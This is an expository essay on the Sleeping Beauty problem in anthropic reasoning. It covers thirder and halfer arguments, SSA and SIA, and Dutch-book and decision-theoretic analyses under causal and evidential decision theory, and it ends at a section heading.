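# Treating anthropic probability puzzles as questions about which bets to take

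## The Sleeping Beauty problem and why its probability is disputed

Anthropic reasoning concerns what to believe when part of the evidence is one's own existence or position in the world. *A Stranger Priority* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes it as assigning credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) both to claims about what the world is like and to claims about which observer one is or what time it is. Beliefs about who, where or when one is are called self-locating beliefs. The Sleeping Beauty problem is the standard example, and philosophers have disagreed about its answer for more than 25 years.

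On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows these rules in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads? People who answer 1/2 are called halfers, and people who answer 1/3 are called thirders.

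In a second version, a machine tosses the coin and, instead of putting anyone to sleep, creates one person on heads or two identical people on tails, in separate and identical rooms. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes this version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and calls it the incubator. The change matters because nobody in the incubator had a credence on Sunday to carry over to waking, and because it is much less obvious that one copy would care what happens to the other.

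### Where the puzzle came from

The idea goes back to the philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990), who argued in *One Self* that all conscious beings are the same person, partly because one's own existence would otherwise be an incredible coincidence. In one of his examples, a mother wakes a sleeper only if his aunt phones a bookshop and learns that it stocks *Huckleberry Finn*. Aunt Bella would have the assistant search the whole shop, while shy aunt Tilly would ask only about the one book nearest the phone. If the sleeper is awake, that is good evidence that Bella made the call. Thirders treat Beauty's waking in a similar way, but the comparison is imperfect because Beauty was certain to wake at least once however the coin landed.

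Game theorists reached the same structure by studying agents who lose information they once had. Example 5 in Piccione and Rubinstein's (1997) *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* is essentially the Sleeping Beauty problem, though it doesn't use that name. They considered a rule that matches an agent's belief about where she is to the long-run proportion of times she would be there. In Example 5, this rule gives 1/3 to each of the three possible situations. Elga (2000) brought the problem to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. He credits Robert Stalnaker with the name and notes that Stalnaker had learned of such cases from Zuboff's unpublished work.

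### Elga's argument for 1/3 and Lewis's for 1/2

When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Elga asks what Beauty should think if she learns a little more.

If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, Monday and Tuesday would look exactly alike to her, so she should consider them equally likely. She should therefore give tails-and-Monday the same credence as tails-and-Tuesday before she learns how the coin landed.

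Now suppose she learns only that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it, and Elga holds that her credence should not depend on which schedule they follow. If the toss is still to come, she is predicting a fair coin toss, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Heads-and-Monday must therefore have the same credence as tails-and-Monday. All three situations now have equal credence, and these credences must add up to 1, so heads gets 1/3.

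Elga admits that this is an odd change of mind. Beauty gave heads 1/2 on Sunday, and by Monday she hasn't ruled out any way the world could be. He explains that her position in time has become relevant to the coin. If it is Monday, heads has a chance of 1/2, and if it is Tuesday, heads is impossible. Her credence in heads is the average of these two values, weighted by how likely she finds each day: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

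David Lewis replied in 2001 that the change of mind is a mistake. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) reconstructs the principle behind his reply as the claim that only new relevant evidence can change a credence. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin, and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Lewis agrees with Elga that the probability of tails should be split evenly between the two days, so he assigns 1/4 to tails and Monday and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday.

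When Beauty is told that it is Monday, she rules out tails-and-Tuesday, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. If the coin is to be tossed on Monday night, she is now two-thirds confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads. Lewis accepted this. Many others have found it too implausible to accept, although, as Ackermans notes, they have generally allowed that the position is coherent.

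### The general rules behind the two answers

Each answer applies a general rule that people also use well outside this experiment. In *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom (2000) proposed the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself. SSA leaves each possible world's probability unchanged and divides it among the observers in that world. Under the rival Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which Carlsmith defends as the better rule, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist. SIA gives twice the weight to a world with twice as many observers in your position.

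For Beauty, with her own wakings as the reference class, Armstrong works out the credences on waking, and the rest follow by division:

| Beauty's credence on waking | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday, if tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
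| Monday, if heads | 1 | 1 |
| Heads, if Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The SSA column depends on keeping the reference class small. Suppose Beauty also counts N bystanders who exist whichever way the coin lands. Then one of the N + 1 members of the class is a waking Beauty if the coin lands heads, and two of the N + 2 members are if it lands tails. Once she notices that she is Beauty, her credence in heads becomes (N + 2)/(3N + 4). That is 1/2 with no bystanders, 3/7 with one and about 0.35 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as N grows. So SSA yields the halfer answer only if the reference class leaves out the bystanders, and SSA includes no rule for deciding whom to leave out. Under SIA, the bystanders don't change her credence.

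### Three intuitions that do not fit together

Armstrong traces much of the dispute to a conflict between three claims that all seem right: Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, it should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, and she should get from the first credence to the second by ordinary updating. Ordinary updating means ruling out the possibilities she has learned are false and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

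Beauty's credence in heads can't reasonably be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. Let t be her credence on waking that the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday. If her credence in heads is 1/2 on waking, then ruling out Tuesday makes it (1/2) ÷ (1 − t). This equals 1/2 only if t is zero, which would require her to be sure on waking that it isn't Tuesday, and she has no grounds for that.

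Thirders therefore give up the credence of 1/2 in heads on waking, and halfers who follow Lewis give it up on learning that it is Monday. A third camp, the double halfers, keeps 1/2 in both cases and gives up ordinary updating. Mikaël Cozic, for example, would have Beauty use a rule called imaging. When she learns that it is Monday, her credence in tails-and-Tuesday moves to its nearest neighbour, tails-and-Monday, and her credence in heads stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, objects that imaging suits cases where something in the world has changed, as when somebody takes balls out of a box. The date may change during the experiment, but the result of the coin toss does not.

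### Why counting does not settle it

An obvious way to try to settle the probability is to run the experiment many times and count the results. In 1,000 runs, with 500 heads and 500 tails, Beauty wakes 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails. If she guesses tails at every waking, she is right in half of the experiments (500 of 1,000) and in two thirds of her guesses (1,000 of 1,500). Both figures are correct and undisputed. According to *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), some observers have concluded that the problem is ill-posed.

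Berry Groisman's version of this view, which Zhang recounts, replaces Beauty with a box. The experimenter tosses a coin and puts one green ball in the box if it lands heads, or two red balls if it lands tails. After many tosses, the experimenter has put in green half of the time, but a ball drawn at random from the box is green only a third of the time. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is more like asking about the draw, while Zhang thinks it is more like asking what the experimenter puts in. Zhang compares the thirder to a gambler who wins 1 on heads and 2 on tails. A third of the gambler's winnings come from heads, but it would be silly to conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3.

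Comparing wakings to a gambler's winnings weakens the thirder's argument less than it seems to. The argument is that Beauty is in one of several possible wakings and doesn't know which, and nobody can be in a coin in a gambler's pocket in that sense. Counting wakings as mere winnings therefore assumes that the argument fails, though a thirder who insists on counting by wakings likewise assumes that it succeeds.

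Speaking only of degrees of belief, rather than frequencies, doesn't help either. A well-calibrated person who gives a claim a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time. Armstrong asks whether, for Beauty, this means half the times she answers or half the experiments.

### The dispute in 2026

Ackermans says most published positions are thirder, and adds an argument for that view that starts from Lewis's own principle. In it, Beauty has a lucid dream early on Monday and another early on Tuesday, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she knows that she is asleep but not what day it is. She has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so by Lewis's principle she gives heads 1/2. Some of that 1/2 must go to heads-and-Tuesday, so heads-and-Monday gets a smaller amount, x. When the researchers then wake her, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday. Ordinary updating makes her credence in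 heads x ÷ (x + 1/2), which is below 1/2 for any x below 1/2. If she also considers the two days equally likely while dreaming, and independent of the coin, then x is 1/4 and her credence in heads on waking is 1/3.

A halfer can answer that a Beauty who dreams is in a different predicament from one who doesn't. Ackermans replies that having dreamt is no evidence about the coin, so anyone who thinks credences should depend on evidence alone must treat the two Beauties alike. That seems right, but halfers can still reject that premise, and Ackermans does not claim to have refuted the double halfers.

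He also argues against a halfer defence that Schwarz published in 2025. Schwarz proposes that on Sunday Beauty should adopt the updating rule that gives her the best average expected accuracy at the moments when she will next use it. Ackermans calculates that this yields 1/2 if the researchers erase her Monday memories only on tails, 1/3 if they erase them either way, and 3/7 if they erase every waking. It is hard to see why her credence on Monday should depend on what she will remember on Wednesday.

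On the other side, Zhang, a physicist at Oxford, argues that 1/2 is the only correct answer and that Elga's Monday step relies on unstated information. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, learning that it is Monday tells Beauty that the coin has not been tossed yet. If they toss it on Sunday, she doesn't learn this, and Zhang calculates that her credence in heads should rise to 2/3. But that calculation assumes credences of 1/2 for heads-and-Monday and 1/4 for tails-and-Monday, which are the figures in dispute. Zhang also keeps ordinary updating and grants that, when the toss comes late, Beauty's credence in heads on learning that it is Monday is 1/2. Together these seem to imply that her credence in heads on waking should be 1/3 if the toss is late and 1/2 if it is early, even though the wakings fall on the same days in both cases.

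The thirder position also has a weak point, which appears in another defence of 1/3 from the same year. Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, imagines a prince who has lost track of the day and opens the door of Beauty's laboratory. She spends twice as much time awake on tails as on heads, so if he finds her awake he should lower his credence in heads to 1/3. On this argument, his visit tells Beauty nothing about the coin, so her credence should already have been 1/3. The same calculation works for a copied Beauty with two laboratories, since the prince is certain to find someone behind the door he picks on tails but has an even chance on heads. A halfer will reply that the prince learned something by finding her awake, because he might have found her asleep or found an empty room, whereas Beauty could never have found herself asleep or absent. This is the original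 disagreement between Elga and Lewis, over whether being awake *now* is evidence for someone who was bound to be awake at some point.

### From what to believe to what to do

A person's credence can ordinarily be measured by the prices she considers fair for bets. On the account that goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, her credence in rain is 1/3 if she regards a third of a pound as the fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Prices that break the rules of probability leave her open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. This method doesn't work for Beauty because the number of tickets she buys depends on how the coin fell.

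Her choices on the two days are also linked decisions, meaning that they cannot come out independently of each other. If Beauty wakes twice in the same state of mind, she will presumably choose the same way both times, just as two calculators of the same make give the same answer to the same sum. The main theories of rational choice differ in how they treat linked decisions.

Suppose that a woman and her exact copy sit in separate rooms, each with a button that costs the presser £1 and gives the other £3. Each wants money only for herself. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best effects. Pressing her button doesn't affect what the copy does and leaves her £1 worse off either way, so she doesn't press. The copy reasons the same way, and neither gains anything. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news about how things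 turn out. She presses, because that would mean that the copy is pressing too and that both end up £2 ahead.

A different approach is to choose an ex ante policy, a rule for acting that the agent judges before she learns anything about her place in the world. Suppose the researchers pay Beauty £1 for every correct guess. On Sunday she can work out that "always guess tails" earns £2 half the time, an average of £1, while "always guess heads" averages 50p. If they instead pay at most £1 per experiment, each policy averages 50p and she has no reason to prefer either. Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for the coin and don't depend on what she will believe when she wakes up.

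Choosing a policy doesn't remove every difficulty, though. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that an agent with imperfect recall can choose the best plan and then, with the same preferences and no new information, find reason to depart from it when it is time to act.

Still, the Sunday calculations suggest that we can avoid the dispute by asking what Beauty should do and leaving her credence open. Armstrong makes this proposal most explicitly, in a theory that decides such cases using the coin's ordinary odds, the links between Beauty's decisions, and what she wants. The theory requires details that the original puzzle leaves out, such as how often the researchers pay out and whether the Beauty who wakes on Monday cares about the one who may wake on Tuesday.

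## Trying to read Beauty's credence off her bets

Philosophers first brought bets into the Sleeping Beauty problem to answer the question about probability. They hoped to find a Dutch book that works only against people with one of the two credences. Christopher Hitchcock made the best-known attempt in 2004, arguing that a halfer will agree to a set of bets on which she is certain to lose.

### Hitchcock's Dutch book

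Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, presents Hitchcock's bets with slightly better terms, so that Beauty strictly prefers taking each bet to declining it. On Sunday the bookie offers a bet that wins £15 + e on tails and loses £15 − 2e on heads, where e is a few pence. Each time Beauty wakes, he offers a bet that wins £10 + e on heads and loses £10 − e on tails.

| Beauty's gain in pounds | Heads | Tails |
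|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −15 + 2e | 15 + e |
| Monday bet | 10 + e | −10 + e |
| Tuesday bet | none | −10 + e |
| Total | −5 + 3e | −5 + 3e |

A halfer gives heads 1/2 on Sunday and 1/2 on waking, so each bet looks slightly better than fair to her, but together they cost her almost £5 however the coin lands. A thirder takes the Sunday bet but turns down the waking bet because, at her waking credence of 1/3 in heads, it loses about £3.33 on average. She would accept it only if the bookie offered more than £20 on heads for every £10 she risks on tails.

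Bets of this kind can't guarantee a loss for someone who holds out for those terms. Suppose Beauty gains a on heads and b on tails from the Sunday bet, and c on heads and d on tails from each waking bet. She takes the Sunday bet only if a + b is above zero and the waking bet only if c + 2d is above zero. Since she makes the waking bet once on heads and twice on tails, her totals are a + c on heads and b + 2d on tails. These add up to more than zero, so they can't both be losses.

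The bookie must also know no more than Beauty, because anyone can lose to a better-informed bookie. Hitchcock therefore has the bookie sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty, which forces him to offer the same bet at every waking. This condition rules out a rival book against thirders, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern supported. In that book, Beauty bets £15 on heads on Sunday, and on Monday she takes a bet that loses £20 on heads and wins £10 on tails. She loses £5 either way, but only if the bookie offers no bet on Tuesday. If she knows his plan, she can infer from his offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she declines. If he repeats the offer on Tuesday, she ends up £5 ahead on tails.

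### Bets that exist only when they lose

In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), Bradley and Leitgeb accept Hitchcock's arithmetic but reject his conclusion. They argue that Beauty should bet as if heads had probability 1/3, but that this is no reason for her to believe that it does. They support this with two cases in which the right credence seems obvious and the right bet doesn't match it.

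In the case called Forgery, a bookie offers you a bet on heads after a fair toss. If the coin landed tails, the money is real. If it landed heads, someone has swapped all the notes for forgeries that neither you nor the bookie can detect. You should refuse the bet at any odds, since you can lose real money but win only worthless paper. Yet nothing you have seen is evidence about how the coin landed, so your credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

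The hallucination case is closer to Beauty's situation. On tails, you get two real offers to bet on heads. On heads, you get one real offer and hallucinate another, in an order you don't know. You therefore have the same experiences either way. Bradley and Leitgeb give a probability of 1/4 to each of four possibilities: the first real bet on tails, the second real bet on tails, the real bet on heads, and the imaginary bet on heads. For an even-money bet with stake s, the average result is −s/4 − s/4 + s/4 + 0, a loss of a quarter of the stake. You break even only if the prize is twice the stake, which is what a thirder demands. These odds don't match your credence of 1/2 in heads because the size or existence of the bet depends on the outcome, and you can't tell when this has happened.

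These cases show that fair odds can differ from credences, but the step from Hallucination to Beauty is less secure. Someone who may be hallucinating discounts the prize because the bet in front of him may not exist, whereas any bet that Beauty meets while awake is real. Bradley and Leitgeb say that her Monday bet is fair and her Tuesday bet is bad, so their sum is negative. But a halfer who follows Lewis thinks the Monday bet is better than fair, since her credence in heads, given that it is Monday, is 2/3. By her own credences, an even-money bet of £10 on heads has an expected value of (1/2)(10) − (1/4)(10) − (1/4)(10) = 0. To refuse it, she needs a reason to count the other bet she would face if the coin landed tails, as well as the one in front of her.

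### How a halfer can refuse

Arntzenius (2002) anticipated this in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty*. He noticed that only a halfer who follows CDT would accept the bets in a Dutch book like Hitchcock's, and he compared her situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Briggs works through the calculation.

Under CDT, a halfer counts only her current bet, which wins her £10 + e on heads and loses her £10 − e on tails. Her expected gain is (1/2)(10 + e) + (1/2)(−10 + e) = e, so she accepts.

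A halfer who follows EDT also counts the linked bet at the other tails waking, so her expected payoff is (1/2)(10 + e) + (1/2)(−20 + 2e) = −5 + 1.5e. This is negative when e is small, so she refuses the bet while still believing that heads has probability 1/2, and Hitchcock's Dutch book against her fails.

One could also accept the loss and deny that it shows anything wrong. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post from 2008, defends this response for halfers who follow CDT. In its version, each waking bet costs £40 and pays £100 on heads, and a Sunday bet costs £65 and pays £140 on tails. If Beauty takes every bet, she loses £5 however the coin lands. But if she expects to take the bet at the other waking, should there be one, refusing now would leave her £65 down on heads and £35 up on tails, which for a halfer is an average loss of £15. Taking the bet is therefore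 the best she can do at each waking on her own, though she would do better to refuse at both. She is like one of two copies who would both be better off if both refused.

A commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Two copies with separate purses have conflicting interests, while Beauty's wakings share one purse. The post's author replied that the payoffs are the same whoever owns the purse, which is true for a halfer. But for a thirder who follows CDT, the waking bet has an average payoff of (1/3)(60) − (2/3)(40), a loss of about £6.67, so she refuses it whatever she expects to do at the other waking. The dilemma arises only for someone who already gives heads a probability of 1/2, so it can't show that this credence isn't the source of the problem.

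### Briggs's Dutch book and the bettor at 1/5

If EDT rescues halfers, it gets thirders into trouble. Briggs constructs a book against a thirder who follows EDT:

| Beauty's gain in pounds | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 15 + 2e | −15 + e |
| Monday bet | −20 + e | 5 + e |
| Tuesday bet | none | 5 + e |
| Total | −5 + 3e | −5 + 3e |

On waking, this Beauty has a credence of 2/3 in tails and assumes she collects twice if the coin lands tails. She values the waking bet at (1/3)(−20 + e) + (2/3)(10 + 2e), which comes to 5e/3, so she accepts it and loses almost £5 overall.

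Beauty has counted the second tails waking twice, once in her credence and again in her winnings. This also makes her oddly cautious about betting on heads. If a bet loses £10 on tails, she sees a 2/3 chance of losing £20, so she wants at least £40 on heads. Someone with a credence of 1/5 in heads and only one bet to consider would want the same terms.

Let a waking bet win W on heads and lose L on tails, and suppose that Beauty cares only about her total money. There are four combinations of credence and decision theory:

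| Beauty | Value she puts on the bet | Accepts if | Bets as if heads had probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder, CDT | W/3 − 2L/3 | W > 2L | 1/3 |
| Halfer, EDT | W/2 − L | W > 2L | 1/3 |
| Halfer, CDT | W/2 − L/2 | W > L | 1/2 |
| Thirder, EDT | W/3 − 4L/3 | W > 4L | 1/5 |

A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT take the same bets. Someone who sees Beauty bet at 1/3 therefore cannot work out her credence without knowing her decision theory, or vice versa.

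Briggs proves that both of these Beauties are immune to Dutch books, in the original problem and in others like it. The proof compares Beauty with an imaginary agent who bets once in each possible world, at stakes scaled up by the number of wakings. By an established theorem, nobody can make a Dutch book against that agent if she updates in the ordinary way, and any Dutch book against Beauty could be turned into one against the agent. Briggs assumes that Beauty chooses alike at all wakings she can't tell apart, that taking a bet is no evidence about the coin, and that a bet brings nothing except its stated payoff. Briggs concludes that people who accept CDT should be thirders and those who accept EDT should be halfers.

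The halfer in this result is a double halfer. She follows what Briggs calls the Halfer Rule, which discards the possible worlds that the evidence rules out and scales up the rest in proportion, ignoring how many wakings each contains. Learning that it is Monday rules out no world, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Lewis's halfer raises hers to 2/3, and in 2008 Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed that this exposes her to a simpler Dutch book. Suppose she bets £15 on tails at even money on Sunday. On Monday the bookie tells her what day it is and offers a bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £20 on tails, which is fair at a credence of 2/3. With a small sweetener she takes both bets, and she loses about £5 however the coin lands. The bookie hides nothing from her and offers only one bet during a waking, so EDT protects her no better than CDT.

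Measuring the accuracy of Beauty's beliefs instead of her winnings still supports both 1/3 and 1/2. Let x be her credence in heads, and score her error at each waking as (1 − x)² on heads and x² on tails. If we add up her errors across wakings, the expected score is (1/2)(1 − x)² + x², which is lowest at x = 1/3. If we average the errors within each experiment, it is (1/2)(1 − x)² + (1/2)x², which is lowest at x = 1/2. Briggs argues that totals suit CDT and averages suit EDT, which again pairs CDT with 1/3 and EDT with 1/2.

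### Two coins and an implausible credence

Beauty can also bet sensibly while holding a credence that is hard to defend. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) describes a case in which researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on Monday and show her the first coin, then wake her on Tuesday and show her the second, with the usual loss of memory in between. She can't tell the coins apart. When she wakes and sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins match?

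The answer is surely 1/2, because one fair coin tells her nothing about whether another landed the same way. But under the Halfer Rule, seeing heads rules out only the world with two tails, leaving heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads with a probability of 1/3 each. The coins match in just one of these, so her credence in a match is 1/3. If she sees tails, the same reasoning gives 1/3. So on Sunday Beauty thinks a match has probability 1/2, while knowing that she will think 1/3 at every waking. The problem gets worse if the researchers later tell her what day it is, because her credence then returns to 1/2 whichever day they name. She can predict this change too, and she neither sleeps nor loses any memory between waking and being told. Thirders don't have this problem. Of the four wakings at which Beauty could see heads, two belong to the world where both coins landed heads, so the probability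 of a match is 2/4.

None of this has to show up in her bets. Suppose a bookie offers her an even-money bet of £10 on a match at every waking. Judged on Sunday, the bet is fair. If she follows EDT and has just seen heads, she counts a £20 win in the heads-heads world, where she sees heads on both days, and a £10 loss in each of the other two, where she sees heads only once. The average is (1/3)(20) − (1/3)(10) − (1/3)(10) = 0. She therefore regards the bet as fair, just as a thirder who follows CDT does, even though she believes that a match has probability 1/3.

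Halfers can avoid the implausible credence by changing their rule, which thirders don't need to do. Conitzer suggests that Beauty treat her present waking as a random draw from the wakings that actually happen to her. If both coins landed heads, she was certain to see heads, and if only one did, her chance was 1/2, so the probability that the coins match is 1/2. But if the researchers wake her only on days when the coin landed heads, the new rule gives 1/3. What Beauty should believe on seeing heads then depends on whether they would have woken her to see tails. In a case described by John Pittard, the rule also gives two people with the same information different credences, and a bookie could profit from the difference.

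### A Dutch book against EDT

The even-money bet was fair for the EDT halfer only because her choice on seeing heads gave her no evidence about her choice on seeing tails. That assumption is strange, since the two situations are perfectly symmetric. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) uses this to construct a set of bets that guarantees her a loss.

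Beauty wakes in a coloured room on both Monday and Tuesday. A fair coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair toss determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday a bookie offers her a bet that costs £20 and pays £42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs £24 and pays £33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

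| Beauty's gain in pounds | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Monday bet | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Tuesday bet | none | 9 | 9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is a good one by anybody's standards. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, three sequences remain possible, each with exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree on 1/3 for each. Under CDT she refuses the bet she is offered there, because it costs £24 and a 2/3 chance of £33 is worth only £22. Under EDT she reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one, which gives her a 2/3 chance of gaining £18 over two days and a 1/3 chance of losing £24, for an average gain of £4. She therefore accepts, and by symmetry she accepts in black rooms too. Combined with the Sunday bet,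 this loses her £2 in every case.

She goes wrong because being in a white room rules out black-then-grey, the sequence in which a black-room bet loses, so she counts only winning black-room bets. Judged on Sunday, accepting at every white or black waking loses £3 on average. The book therefore depends on her doing two things together, linking her decisions across rooms and updating on the colour of the room. A Beauty who linked her decisions but judged the whole policy from Sunday would refuse the bets.

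Briggs's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer attributes the immunity of EDT halfers to two mistakes that usually cancel. EDT counts one choice several times, and halfing gives too little weight to worlds with several indistinguishable wakings. In the coloured rooms, the wakings are similar enough for EDT to link them, but Beauty can tell them apart, so halfing no longer underweights those worlds and EDT's mistake isn't cancelled.

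An EDT agent could say that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black room. This would be reasonable if a brain scan had shown that different parts of her brain make the decision in each room. But Conitzer can equally stipulate a scan showing that colour makes no difference, and the Dutch book still works if she is only 99% sure that she would choose alike in both. A halfer could instead leave the grey waking out of her reference class. Her credence in a grey Tuesday then rises to 1/2 and she rightly refuses the bet, but it is hard to find a reason for leaving that waking out other than that the bookie offers no bet then. The losses don't depend on forgetting, because two psychological twins with a joint account lose in the same way when Conitzer gives them the white-room and black-room bets.

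### How much winnings reveal about credences

None of the books so far has worked against CDT with thirding, which seems to favour thirders, but some other games count against thirding. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) recounts one that James Shaw published in 2013. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and at each waking she presses Left or Right. Always pressing Left earns her £400 on heads and £100 on tails, an average of £250. Always pressing Right earns her £200 either way. If she mixes her choices on tails, she gets £200 for pressing Left on Monday or £100 for pressing Right on Monday.

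A thirder gives heads 1/5 here. Under EDT she values Left at (1/5)(400) + (4/5)(100) = £160 and prefers the £200 from Right. Under CDT, if she assumes she makes the same choice at all her other wakings, she also prefers Right, by £20. A halfer chooses Left and does better on average.

Conitzer answers with a game without a coin toss. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She earns £200 if she never presses Right, £300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and £100 if three times. Suppose she follows causal decision theory and assumes that her other two choices match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her total from £200 to £300. If both are Right, it raises her total from nothing to £100. So she presses Right every time and earns £100, although pressing Left every time would have earned her £200. Nobody disputes her credence of 1/3 in each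 day, and the loss comes from her failure to coordinate her choices across the three days.

A false belief can even increase Beauty's winnings. In another version, a biased coin selects this game with probability 99%. Otherwise, she earns £100 each time she presses Left. With the correct credences she still presses Right every time, and earns £99 on average. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left and earn £201. So, at least under CDT, higher winnings are poor evidence of better credences. Shaw's game still counts against a thirder who follows EDT, though, because her mistake there is the double counting that Briggs exploited.

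Conitzer then looks at additive games, in which Beauty's choices never affect what happens at later wakings and each choice adds its own amount to her total, regardless of her other choices. All the Dutch books above are additive games. He proves that in every additive game a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest expected total, as calculated before the experiment, and that a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. This is the strongest general result for thirders in the betting literature, but it assumes CDT, and Conitzer doubts that it settles what Beauty should believe.

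### Betting for growth

All these calculations assume that Beauty wants the most money on average. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) objects that this aim can ruin someone who bets repeatedly. Suppose a coin toss raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. You gain 5% per toss on average, but one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many tosses you go broke. The Kelly criterion instead recommends stakes that make wealth grow fastest in the long run.

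The paper lets Beauty repeat the experiment indefinitely, betting at even odds and carrying her wealth from one run to the next. At each waking she stakes a fraction b of her wealth on tails. After one run that lands heads and one that lands tails, her wealth is multiplied by (1 − b)(1 + b)², which is highest at b = 1/3. She should also bet nothing on Sunday. To maximise her average wealth instead, she would have to stake everything each time, and the first heads would leave her with nothing.

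Beauty chooses the same stake b before the experiment as she does on waking as a thirder. Before the experiment, with a probability of 1/2 for heads and two bets on tails, she maximises (1/2)log(1 − b) + (1/2) × 2 × log(1 + b). On waking as a thirder, she maximises (1/3)log(1 − b) + (2/3)log(1 + b), which is the same function multiplied by 2/3. The paper proves that no Dutch book can be made against a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her growth rate, and constructs one against a halfer. For instance, a Sunday bet doubles the halfer's wealth on tails and takes about 34% of it on heads. Each waking bet then adds 50% on heads and takes about 32% on tails. She ends up 1.5% poorer on heads and about 8% poorer on tails.

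But that halfer considers only the bet in front of her, as CDT recommends. If she counted both tails bets, as EDT recommends, she would accept exactly the bets the thirder accepts, and the same proof would protect her. The calculation from before the experiment already combines a probability of 1/2 with two bets on tails. The growth criterion changes how much Beauty should stake but leaves the four combinations unchanged. It also doesn't defuse Hitchcock's book, contrary to what the paper suggests. If Beauty has £100,000 and e is 10p, a halfer who considers one bet at a time finds that each of Hitchcock's bets increases her growth rate.

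### A halfer's case against CDT

In 2026 Zhang used the link between credence and decision theory to argue for the halfer answer. If CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty, she should follow EDT, but thirders who follow EDT are vulnerable to Briggs's Dutch book, so she should be a halfer. The argument depends on three objections to CDT.

Zhang first objects that CDT suits choices where the facts beyond our control are already in the past, whereas on Monday Beauty's Tuesday decision is still to come. But under CDT, a fact is beyond Beauty's control if she can't influence it, whenever it occurs. The drug prevents her Monday choice from influencing her Tuesday one.

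Zhang also denies that the CDT halfer faces a sure loss. If the halfer expects to accept Hitchcock's waking bet every time, she can calculate that it brings her −5 + 1.5e on average, which is negative unless e is more than £3.33. A rational Beauty would see this and refuse to take part in the experiment. But a thirder who follows EDT could also work out on Sunday that the waking bets in Briggs's book will bring her −5 + 1.5e on average, and she could refuse too. So if refusing is a good defence against Hitchcock's book, which Zhang wants to dismiss, it is also a good defence against Briggs's book, which Zhang needs.

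The last complaint concerns a case where Beauty wakes 100 times if the coin lands tails. With so many wakings her choices are more likely to differ, which should favour CDT, yet a halfer who follows CDT and always accepts the bet risks about £1,000 to win £10, which is a serious problem for her. A thirder who follows CDT refuses the bet because her credence in heads is 1/101, so the problem may be the halfer's credence rather than CDT.

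Zhang's kind of halfer has a problem even if Beauty should follow EDT. In Conitzer's coloured-rooms case, anyone who follows EDT and links her white-room and black-room choices loses money, whatever her view of the original coin. Draper and Pust's pair of bets also costs this halfer £5 under either decision theory, because Zhang accepts a Monday credence of 2/3 in heads when the toss is early. She could avoid the £5 loss by keeping her credence at 1/2 on Monday, but that would make her a double halfer, a position Zhang rejects.

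## What Beauty should pay for a bet, according to anthropic decision theory

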